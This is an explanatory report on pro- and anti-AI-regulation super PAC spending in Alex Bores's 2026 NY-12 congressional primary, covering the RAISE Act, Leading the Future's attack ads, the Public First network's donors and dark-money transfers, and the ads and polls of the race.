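# Pro-AI-Safety Political Spending in the Alex Bores Race

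## The attack on Alex Bores and the groups formed to answer it

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district (NY-12), a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Two networks of political committees with opposing views on AI regulation spent millions of dollars on the race. Leading the Future, funded by AI investors and executives, attacked Bores because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York safety law for the most powerful AI models. Groups that favor stronger safeguards, chiefly the Public First network, spent more than twice as much to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher. Axios noted the next day in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

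### The candidate, his law and the open seat

Bores grew up in Manhattan and in 2014 joined Palantir, a data analytics company with large government contracts. He left in 2019, worked at several startups, earned a master's degree in computer science along the way and won his Assembly seat in 2022. In a long Politico Magazine report, *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, Nancy Scola (2026) portrayed him as a technocrat. Early in his first term, he charted the conflicts between religious holidays and the state's political filing deadlines, then passed a bill to move the deadlines.

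Bores turned to AI policy in 2024, when he thought Washington was unlikely to turn the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. He and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their protocols for preventing catastrophic misuse, such as the creation of biological weapons, and to disclose serious incidents, or face civil penalties. Bores gave up some provisions, including third-party audits, before the bill passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December.

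The seat came open in September 2025, when Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement. NY-12 covers upper and midtown Manhattan, and *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described it as one of the wealthiest and most Democratic districts in the country. Whoever won the Democratic primary would in effect win the seat. The main contenders listed in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) included Lasher, a former Nadler aide who had his endorsement; George Conway, a former Republican lawyer and critic of President Trump; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher.

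### The legal forms

Most of the money described here never went through a candidate's campaign. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), corporations and very rich people have become a major source of election spending since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, usually through two kinds of organization.

One is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, and it must disclose its donors. It reports the cost of any advertisement that openly backs or attacks a candidate to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) as an independent expenditure, meaning one not coordinated with any campaign.

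The other is the 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may do some election work and generally doesn't have to name its donors. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings list the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Critics call money given this way "dark money". Both networks in the Bores race had a 501(c)(4) alongside their super PACs.

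Under the ban on coordination, Bores could not stop the advertisements against him, or approve or edit the ones that outside groups ran in his favor.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced its launch on August 25, 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its founding backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale (a co-founder of Palantir), and the AI search company Perplexity. They had committed more than $100 million. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* reported that the network had raised more than $125 million by February 2026.

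Two political consultants run it, one from each party. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican firm, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when he was governor of New York. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, a connection Fortune (2025) noted at the launch. The group is modeled on Fairshake. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that the crypto industry spent over $130 million through super PACs in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent crypto skeptic, and that Congress has since become much friendlier to the industry.

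The blogger danieleth explained the method in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. The group praises or attacks candidates on issues voters already care about, such as health care or inflation, without mentioning crypto or AI, so it doesn't need to change voters' minds about the industry. Politicians still know why the money was spent. They learn that one position on a technical subject brings support and the other brings attacks, whatever their own voters think of it.

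Leading the Future says that it supports AI regulation, including "sensible guardrails", but that Congress should set a single national standard. It argues that different rules in each state would slow American companies and help China. A federal standard would override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign for such a law in November 2025.

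The argument for a national standard is a serious one, because a company that releases one model nationwide faces extra costs if fifty legislatures define "safety incident" in fifty ways. But no national standard exists. NOTUS counted two failed attempts in 2025 to get Congress to block state AI regulation, and in June 2026 Brown and colleagues described the industry as essentially unregulated at the federal level. If the state laws fall before Congress has written a replacement, there will be no binding rules at all. Most of the dispute between the two networks is over whether to remove the state laws before a federal one is in place.

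### Why Bores, and what the ads said

On November 16, 2025, a caller told Bores that Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, had made him its main enemy and would spend "millions" against him. The super PAC announced this publicly the next day, and Bores was its first target. Three weeks after the call, the figure was at least $10 million, according to Bores (2026) in The Nation.

Moffatt and Vlasto gave their reasons in a statement that CNBC reported and Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reprinted. They called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" and said that America needed "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the group, told NOTUS that it would back leaders who "set aside politics to establish a clear, consistent national framework" and help the country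 win the race against China. Vlasto was blunter with Scola, calling Bores an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem, meaning people who think that unchecked AI could threaten human survival, many of them linked to the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use data to direct charity where it does the most good, and some of Bores's donors came from that movement.

New York suited the group for other reasons too. It was one of the four states, with California, Illinois and Ohio, where Leading the Future had said it would begin. Manhattan is full of journalists, so a fight there would get noticed. The risk was also small, because any single candidate in a crowded primary is likely to lose. A person familiar with AI political spending anonymously described the strategy to Scola as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory."

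Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, began advertising in December 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. Its first ad called the act "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would crush innovation and cost New York jobs. It also showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned crypto executive who had been a major funder of effective altruism, in an orange jumpsuit. At the same time, Leading the Future released an ad in Texas for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate running on American "AI dominance", and Vlasto told Scola that he wanted the contrast. The Texas ad did not mention AI.

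Six weeks later Think Big stopped talking about AI in New York as well. In a new television and digital ad, it told voters that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, during his years at Palantir. ICE raids were leading the news at the time, and agents had shot and killed a person in Minnesota. Bores has said he never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and quit the company because he objected to it. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging "false and defamatory statements". Think Big kept going. It had spent $326,000 on the Palantir ad, compared with nearly $120,000 on the December one, according to a news report that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. In early February Leading the Future posted another ad, about Palantir employees who were donating to Bores's campaign.

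The line of attack was odd for a group whose founding donors include a Palantir co-founder. Vlasto did not claim that it concerned AI policy. He told Scola that the issue would be "potent" in a Democratic primary and that the group would run "the campaign that's most effective".

### A campaign against one man, or a warning to the rest

Adam Billen, vice president of public policy at Encode, a small advocacy group that favors AI regulation, thought Leading the Future used the December ad to tell politicians what had angered it and the Palantir ad to show them the consequences. He told Scola that Leading the Future's goal was "to scare other legislators into submission" rather than to stop Bores. Bores said much the same.

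Billen is a partisan in this fight, but Leading the Future's conduct gives his reading considerable support. When the group pledged to stop Bores, it also sent a message to other politicians by promising to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates" in other states, as quoted in Encode's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, an excerpt from a Politico article. The group later accepted the amended RAISE Act, as Brown and colleagues reported, but kept attacking Bores, who wrote it. It also could not expect his defeat to produce a congressman hostile to state AI laws, because his main rival had supported the same bill.

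The group's own explanation is still partly credible. Bores told NOTUS that he wanted to write more AI safety rules once in the House, so a network that wants Congress to pass a lighter national law had a direct reason to keep him out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that the three Democrats the network endorsed in May 2026 had all said that AI needs rules. Billen probably goes too far in treating the race as incidental. A threat works best when the target loses, so Leading the Future had good reason to want to defeat Bores as well as warn other politicians.

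### Public First

The response came from two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart. Carson, who represented Oklahoma as a Democrat and was one of the party's moderate "Blue Dogs", has since become a prominent AI safety advocate. Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026) cites a November 2026 Politico report that he was likely to run for president. Stewart, who represented Utah as a Republican, was already working on AI. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) announced on October 15, 2025 that he was chair of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

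Carson and Stewart set up a nonprofit and separate super PACs for each party, aiming to raise $50 million for the midterms. In a press release, they promised to defend the public against "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation" (quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, via The Hill). Carson runs Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart runs Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans, according to the campaign finance tracker Citation Needed. The network's other two groups are Public First PAC, a bipartisan committee, and Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit. The split by party is useful because a Republican primary voter and a Manhattan Democrat are unlikely to trust the same messenger.

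The network's fullest list of aims appears in the announcement that Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, published on February 12 when it gave Public First Action $20 million. There are four:

- transparency rules that let the public see how the developers of the most powerful models manage risk;
- a strong federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
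- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals;
- targeted rules on the nearest dangers, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Public First's stated program is closer to Leading the Future's than the advertising suggests. Both networks say they want a national law and talk about staying ahead of China. They disagree about the conditions for preempting state laws. Public First would keep laws like the RAISE Act in force until Congress passes something tougher, while Leading the Future regards those laws as the problem.

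Carson argued for entering elections because politicians would still be afraid of "a Death Star of $100 million", even though polls already showed broad support for AI safety rules, and because nobody had offered them a "countervailing voice" in the crypto fight. He thought half the money would be enough, telling NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public sentiment than $100 million and 15%. The blogger danieleth agreed, arguing that each extra dollar of advertising has less effect than the one before, so the smaller network should get more for its money.

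The weak point is that a voter can favor AI rules and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The Palantir ads relied on this by appealing to Manhattan Democrats' dislike of ICE rather than their views on AI.

### Which came first

Carson and Stewart announced Public First on Tuesday, November 25, 2025, eight days after Leading the Future named Bores. (Scola puts the launch in mid-November, but the Institute for Family Studies says it was a Tuesday, and the New York Times first reported it the day after Build American AI announced its $10 million campaign.) The order of events suggests, but does not establish, that the new network was formed to help Bores.

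The groups opposing Leading the Future were almost certainly in preparation before anyone named Bores as a target. Eight days is very little time to create a nonprofit and two super PACs, and AI safety activists, donors and Anthropic employees had already been talking "for a while" about how to counter Leading the Future, according to the Times report as summarized in Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*. It is unclear how long they had been talking. The organizers had joked about calling themselves "z16a", which swaps the first and last letters of Andreessen Horowitz's nickname, a16z, and Carson said he hoped eventually to match the other side's $100 million. Both the joke and the fundraising goal were about Leading the Future and its donors. Brown and colleagues, reporting for the Associated Press, likewise wrote that Public First existed explicitly to counter Leading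 the Future and had grown out of a nonprofit that Carson helped fund.

Carson and Stewart had promised politicians that they would not face the industry's money alone, and the public attack on Bores over an AI safety law gave the two a race in which to act on that promise. Public First's Democratic arm entered the race only in February 2026, about three months after the launch, with $450,000 in support of Bores. By then, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

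## Where the supporting money came from

Most of the money spent supporting Bores came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First network's Democratic arm. The PAC had raised $20.7 million by September 30, 2026, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which Transformer, a publication on AI politics, compiles from FEC records. About $15.4 million of that, or three quarters, came from Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which does not name its donors. Anthropic has announced two gifts to the nonprofit but says neither could go toward elections. The public therefore doesn't know who paid for most of the advertising that supported Bores.

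### From donor to advertisement

Donors' money reached Jobs and Democracy PAC mainly through Public First Action and Public First PAC, the network's bipartisan super PAC, which must name anyone who gives more than $200. A few people also gave directly to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The largest of these gifts was $100,000 from Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher.

Most of the money for Bores moved in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action, the nonprofit, again gave about three quarters of this money.

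The trail of the $10 million stops at the nonprofit. The $3.3 million leads back to individual people, because Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) gives the date of each gift and each transfer to Jobs and Democracy PAC (FEC committee C00928374). The large ones were these:

| Date in 2026 | Into Public First PAC | Out to Jobs and Democracy PAC |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | $1,000,000 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | |
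| May 22 to June 3 | | $1,300,000 in three transfers |
| June 8 | $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike, both of Anthropic | |
| June 10 | $250,000 from Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic and $250,000 from Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind | |
| June 11 | $500,000 from Shauna Kravec of Anthropic | |
| June 12 | | $2,000,000 |

Public First PAC had about $446,000 at the start of April. That was too little to cover its first three transfers to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so at least $850,000 of Amodei's $1 million gift must have gone toward them. After those transfers and the committee's running costs, roughly $89,000 was left, so nearly all of the $2 million sent on June 12 must have come from the five gifts received in the preceding days. People at Anthropic gave about 93% of what Public First PAC raised that quarter.

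In a notice dated June 10, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported paying Bryson Gillette, a firm in Santa Barbara, California, $212,520 for television advertising and $209,269 for digital advertising in support of Bores.

Voters could see only part of this before the June 23 primary. Super PACs must report large ad purchases within a day or two, although the FEC later questioned whether this one had always met the deadline. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information*, dated August 5, the committee said it had tightened its procedures. Donors' names came out more slowly. Jobs and Democracy PAC's last full report before the vote covered only the period through June 3, and Public First PAC filed its report on July 15. The filings available on primary day did not show Amodei's gift or the five gifts in June.

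The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes late transfers between committees as a way for spenders to hide their identities until after a vote. Nothing in these filings indicates that the donors timed their donations for that reason, and the timing could also be explained by campaigns costing the most in their final weeks. Whatever the reason, voters did not learn who the donors were until after the vote.

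### How much of the nonprofit's money has a known source

On June 30, a week after the primary, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. In April, Carson had said the group had more than $50 million in cash on hand, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Both figures come from the group itself, and Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* cautioned that there was no way to confirm the $80 million.

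The nonprofit's only publicly known donor at that point was Anthropic, which gave $20 million. The source of at least $60 million, three quarters of the claimed total, is not public. The group's total may also include the roughly $4 million that named individuals had given directly to the super PACs, in which case the unexplained amount is closer to $56 million. In a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had contributed, but the story includes no names or amounts.

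By the end of September, the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. The Republican arm had received another $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The total is about $24.3 million. If the claim of $80 million is right, the nonprofit sent less than a third of its money to its own super PACs. The rest could have gone to policy work, issue advertising or other election groups, or it could be unspent.

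### The restriction on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic made its first gift in February 2026 and announced a second, also of $20 million, on July 21, four weeks after the primary. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Anthropic had not mentioned this in the February announcement. It had complained there about the "vast resources" going to political organizations on the other side, so a reader could easily have taken the gift for campaign money, as journalists did. Bloomberg's headline that day was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

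Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* made the restriction public in April, after neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit had disclosed it for two months. Three days after the primary, Fortune (2026) still wrote that two AI companies had "just spent $27 million" on the race. The public record doesn't support that for either company. Leading the Future's donor was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, rather than OpenAI, and Anthropic says its money couldn't be used on the race.

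The effect of such a restriction depends on how the organization planned to spend its other funds. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of its other donors' money on polling, policy staff and issue ads, Anthropic's gift could have paid for all of that instead, freeing the other $20 million for the super PACs. The election budget would then have been $20 million larger, even though none of Anthropic's dollars reached an election. If the group had planned to spend everything on elections, the gift would have paid for new education work and left the election budget unchanged. The real effect probably lies between the two, and could be determined only from the group's own budget.

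Because the nonprofit is a 501(c)(4), elections cannot be its main activity. A large sum that it must spend on something else therefore also allows it to do more election work.

The restriction would have constrained the group only if it had run short of other money. By its own account, it raised $60 million from other donors, more than double the $24.3 million it passed to its super PACs. But if Carson's totals were so wrong that other donors gave less than $24.3 million, the group must have used some of Anthropic's money for the transfers. Outsiders can verify the transfers, but they would need the nonprofit's books and the terms of the gifts to check where the money for them came from. The nonprofit's tax return will eventually show its total income and political spending, but not its donors' names.

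Anthropic may also have had a legal reason for the restriction, because federal contractors are not allowed to fund political committees. Neither of its announcements mentions contracting law. In January, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* asked whether Anthropic might get around the ban by giving through Public First. The penalties for violations are light. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 super PAC donation in the 2020 cycle.

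The restricted money can still reach voters through issue advertisements. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) noted that such a nonprofit may run these ads, which promote a policy without asking anyone to vote for a particular candidate. Anthropic's people can also support candidates openly. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC, which was free to use it for or against candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In April the company formed AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee that may give to candidates directly. Employees fund it voluntarily, up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

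### Donors outside the Public First network

Two other super PACs supported Bores, and each depended largely on one person.

Chris Larsen, a billionaire from the cryptocurrency company Ripple, provided nearly all of You Can Push Back's money. The committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that he had given $3,514,412 by May 31, all but $1,500 of what it had raised. The American Prospect identifies Larsen as an investor in Anthropic. Besides supporting Bores, the committee later spent over $976,000 on Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado.

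Dream NYC was smaller and raised money from AI researchers and Wall Street traders. In its report for April 1 to June 3, Dream NYC (2026) listed $500,000 from Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, $200,000 from Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI, and $50,000 from Zane Grube, a trader at Jane Street. According to Transformer's tracker, Ziegler had already given $290,000 by the end of March, and Dylan Mavrides, another Jane Street employee, had given $100,000. Ziegler's total of $790,000 was about two thirds of the $1.2 million the group had raised by early June.

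AI company employees also gave to Bores's own campaign, and this was the only AI money he controlled. The law limits each person to $3,500 per election. Transformer reported that by early June the tracker had counted 56 contributions from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, plus $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees. With smaller sums from Microsoft and Meta staff, the total was about $357,000. This was small next to the super PACs' millions, but it shows that some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the industry campaign against Bores strongly enough to donate to his campaign.

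### The case against secret donors

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objected to the nonprofit's role. It accepted that funding transparency may not be vital for an advocacy group's educational work, but saw a problem when such a group sends money to super PACs, whose funders would otherwise be public. By this standard, the Public First network did worse than its opponent, Leading the Future, whose super PAC took money directly from its founding backers. Anyone could look up who was paying for the attacks on Bores, although Leading the Future's nonprofit arm doesn't have to name its donors either.

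The usual defense of taking money from undisclosed donors is that the practice is common. The four main super PACs working to elect Democrats and Republicans to Congress took $197.7 million from affiliated nonprofits with undisclosed donors between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026). Some of Public First's donors may also have a good reason for privacy, if they work for companies whose leaders fund the other side. But employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave to pro-safety super PACs under their own names, which weakens that argument.

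Public First Action's role was harder to see in Colorado, where it gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. Latino Victory Fund spent the same amount on advertising to help Rutinel. Neither group announced the arrangement before he won his primary on June 30, and Transformer reported it the next day. A Public First spokesman confirmed the contributions and said that Latino Victory Fund had decided which ads to run. The transfer was legal. In Manhattan, the network advertised through its own committee, so voters could find out that an AI policy group was behind the ads, but not who had supplied most of the group's money.

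Public First asks the public to judge Leading the Future by its funders, but the public can't judge Public First in the same way. This is awkward for a network whose first demand is transparency from AI companies, although safety information about a powerful model and the name of a political donor serve different purposes.

### Whether Anthropic is buying rules that suit it

The other main criticism is about motive. James Andrew Lewis, in the New York Post in September 2026, accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its rivals. Citation Needed's *Public First* likewise mentions critics who think the company is promoting policies that would help its own business.

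In February, Anthropic said that effective AI governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. In July it also called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Any such law would apply to Anthropic's own products.

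The rules would spare small developers until they built models as powerful as the leaders', which is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to keep small competitors out. It is a weaker answer for large rivals. The same rule can cost two companies very different amounts, because a developer that already tests for dangerous capabilities and publishes its safety policies has less to change than one that doesn't. Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in its proposals on foreign competition. In the July announcement, the company calls for tighter export controls on chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both would help Anthropic compete with Chinese developers, whatever their effect on national security.

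The donor list also partly supports the critics. In the filings described here, named individuals gave about $8.9 million to the super PACs that backed Bores, including Public First PAC. About $7.6 million of that came from Anthropic's employees, its chief executive and Larsen, an investor in the company. These donors may well believe in the cause, and many AI researchers have worried about the dangers for years. The chief executive and Larsen also have a financial stake in the company, and the employees probably do, since AI firms commonly pay staff partly in shares. The donors who gave through Public First Action could be more varied, as Carson suggests, but he has not published their names.

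## What the money bought in the primary

Leading the Future began advertising against Bores in December 2025 and was still well ahead on spending in early March. By primary day on June 23, his supporters had outspent it by more than two to one, but Bores finished four points behind Lasher.

### How the spending grew

The February figures below come from Bloomberg Government, the March figures from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, the June 4 figures from Transformer's tracker, and the June 17 figures from Brown and colleagues. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) gave the last pair on the day of the vote.

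| Date in 2026 | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $450,000 (announced) | $1.1 million |
| About March 10 | $602,208 | $1.95 million |
| June 4 | $5.5 million | $4.17 million |
| June 17 | more than $10 million | $7.6 million |
| June 23 | $19.4 million | $8.15 million |

Roughly 70% of the money supporting Bores came in the last three weeks. The exact share depends on how much had been spent by June 4, on which sources differ slightly. Transformer put Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending at $3.01 million, but the running total in the PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) works out to about $3.48 million before the purchases of June 5. The difference is close to the $466,518 in ads and mailers that Campaign Finance Dashboard, a website that compiles FEC filings, lists under May 29. Adding the difference brings spending by Bores's supporters to almost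 $6 million by June 4, leaving about $13.4 million, or 69%, for the next nineteen days. Think Big's spending also sped up, but only about half of it came in that period.

The surge followed the large transfers into Jobs and Democracy PAC that spring. The committee had reported spending about $6 million for Bores by June 12, so it must have spent around $9 million in the last eleven days. Early voting was open for most of that time, and Manhattan Democrats had already been seeing ads about Bores for six months.

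*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), published three days after the primary, reported that "pro-safety" super PACs had spent nearly $28 million nationwide on the year's elections, more than two thirds of it for Bores. Groups on the other side had spent $22 million, a little over a third of it against him.

### How much of it was Public First's

Published figures for the Public First network's share differ by about $3 million. The Politico article that Encode reprinted put it at roughly $12 million of more than $18 million in supporting spending. Transformer's tracker listed $15.03 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC as of December 1.

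The higher figure fits the other records better. Subtracting it from $19.4 million leaves about $4.4 million for everyone else. You Can Push Back had reported $1.9 million in independent expenditures by the end of May, and Dream NYC had paid its vendors $1.84 million by mid-June, according to Campaign Finance Dashboard. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that joined the race in its last days, pledged another $250,000. Those three sums come to about $4 million.

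Still, $15 million is close to the most that Jobs and Democracy PAC could afford. By the end of June it had taken in almost $17 million, including $13.3 million that the two other Public First groups sent it from April on, and had spent about $2 million on two other Democratic candidates, Valerie Foushee and Colin Allred. Unless it paid some of its June bills later, it had almost nothing left for running costs. The reported total may also be slightly too high. In its August letter to the FEC, the PAC said its reported independent expenditures still included the original amount of a digital ad purchase that the vendor had fully refunded. The letter doesn't give the amount or the race. Public First's share was therefore probably $15 million or a little less.

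Leading the Future claimed a larger total in a statement to Janssen (2026) for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, saying that Anthropic's allies had spent "$21 million across 5 dark-money super PACs" on Bores. That figure is roughly right, because independent expenditures leave out some of a committee's spending. By the end of May, You Can Push Back had spent another $1.04 million on consultants, a field program, digital management and overheads. "Dark-money" fairly describes Jobs and Democracy PAC but not You Can Push Back, whose filings name Chris Larsen as its main donor.

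### The ads for Bores

Jobs and Democracy PAC spent its money on conventional campaigning. Its purchases from April 28 to June 12, as listed by Campaign Finance Dashboard, include about $2.1 million of digital advertising, $1.6 million of television and $550,000 of mail. The largest was $948,528 of digital advertising on June 10. Dream NYC spent mainly on mail and digital ads. You Can Push Back paid one firm $350,000 to advise on its field program, the part of a campaign that contacts voters in person or by phone.

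Several of the ads were about the people attacking Bores. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break of a televised debate on June 4 were about him. Think Big's ad described him as "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In one of the two friendly ads, a robotic voice played an AI super PAC that Trump's biggest donors had funded to ruin Bores. The other presented him as a champion of the working class.

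Guardrails Alliance took the same approach. Unions and tech workers made up most of its members, and co-founder Shaunna Thomas told the New York Times that the group did not want to fight Leading the Future with "another set of billionaires". The group spent its $250,000 on two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted Bores to lose, according to The American Prospect.

This was a sensible message for Manhattan. Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, all donors to Leading the Future, are also major donors to Trump, so the ads could present every attack on Bores as a reason for Trump's opponents to support him. Voters didn't need to know anything about the RAISE Act to understand the ads. The same was true of Leading the Future's own ads, which had used Palantir and immigration raids against Bores because those subjects moved Democrats. The drawback was that viewers who saw an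 ad about billionaires buying an election might ask who had paid for the ad.

The spending also tied Bores more closely to AI than he had intended. Nguyen wrote that Bores and his campaign had repeatedly said they never planned to center the race on AI safety, and that the feuding super PACs had pushed the label onto him.

### The social media accounts

A few weeks before the vote, Jack Schlossberg claimed on X that bots and fake accounts were working against him on behalf of Bores. Politico investigated and, according to Nguyen, verified that at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts were posting pro-Bores content as part of a coordinated effort. It found evidence suggesting a connection to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. Politico also asked Jobs and Democracy PAC and Dream NYC whether they were responsible.

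The evidence that the accounts were coordinated is stronger than the evidence of who funded them. Nobody has publicly shown who paid for them, or that Bores's campaign knew about them. You Can Push Back's report for May does not mention them. It lists $50,000 to Unfiltered Media Group for "digital campaign management" and several larger consulting fees, but these descriptions are general enough to cover almost any kind of work. Eight accounts are a small operation compared with $19.4 million of spending. They probably mattered most because they gave material to Bores's opponents, who were already telling voters that his support was artificial.

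### Two polls from March

In early March, each network gave Transformer a poll that favored its side. Public First Action's poll had Bores leading with 20%, followed by Lasher at 19%, Schlossberg at 18% and George Conway at 13%. Leading the Future's had Schlossberg at 23%, Conway at 13%, Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%. A third poll, which Conway's campaign commissioned, matched Leading the Future's result for Bores and put Schlossberg at 25% among likely Democratic voters.

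Transformer named the sponsors of the two networks' polls but gave no sample sizes, question wording or interview dates, all of which could matter. A poll of all registered Democrats will favor a famous name like Kennedy more than a poll of regular primary voters, and reading out descriptions of the candidates before asking for a choice can change the answer. Sponsors also choose which polls to release. Many voters were also undecided. The four candidates' shares add up to 70% in Public First's poll and only 53% in Leading the Future's.

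Carson said that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million to smear Bores, "and the result is that he's leading the primary". The poll couldn't show that the spending caused his lead, because it measured the candidates' standing at one moment, when ads from both sides, news coverage and ordinary campaigning had all had some influence. To measure the ads' effect, a pollster would have to compare similar voters who had and had not seen them, ideally by choosing at random which households received a mailer or a digital ad. As Transformer described them, neither network's poll made such a comparison.

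An independent Emerson College poll found Bores and Lasher roughly tied on May 21. Nguyen knew of no later public poll except ones that drew on prediction markets.

### How the support became a liability

By June, Bores's rivals were attacking him over the money spent on his behalf. Moments into the June 4 debate, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by mentioning the AI company trying to defeat him but leaving out Anthropic, which was "spending a million dollars to elect him", and a crypto billionaire who was spending $3.5 million. Schlossberg said Bores's proposed AI rules were "a dream come true" for tech companies. At another debate, he told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

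Lasher's numbers were partly right. Larsen had given $3.5 million to You Can Push Back. Anthropic says that its gifts to Public First Action could not pay for election work, so the claim about the company was wrong as he put it. But a million dollars was also far less than the Public First network had already spent. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, saw the race in similar terms, saying in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

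Bores first answered with a joke, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?", and accused his rivals of spreading "Trump disinformation" from inside the party. After the commercial break he called himself "terrifying to Trump's megadonors". None of this explained why people at Anthropic wanted him elected. In mid-June he gave Brown and colleagues a fuller reply. He said that "AI megadonors" had started the fight by pledging $10 million to stop him, and that everyone who favored AI safety, "from teachers to tech workers", had since united on the other side. In his view the race was between two ideologies, and the companies were incidental.

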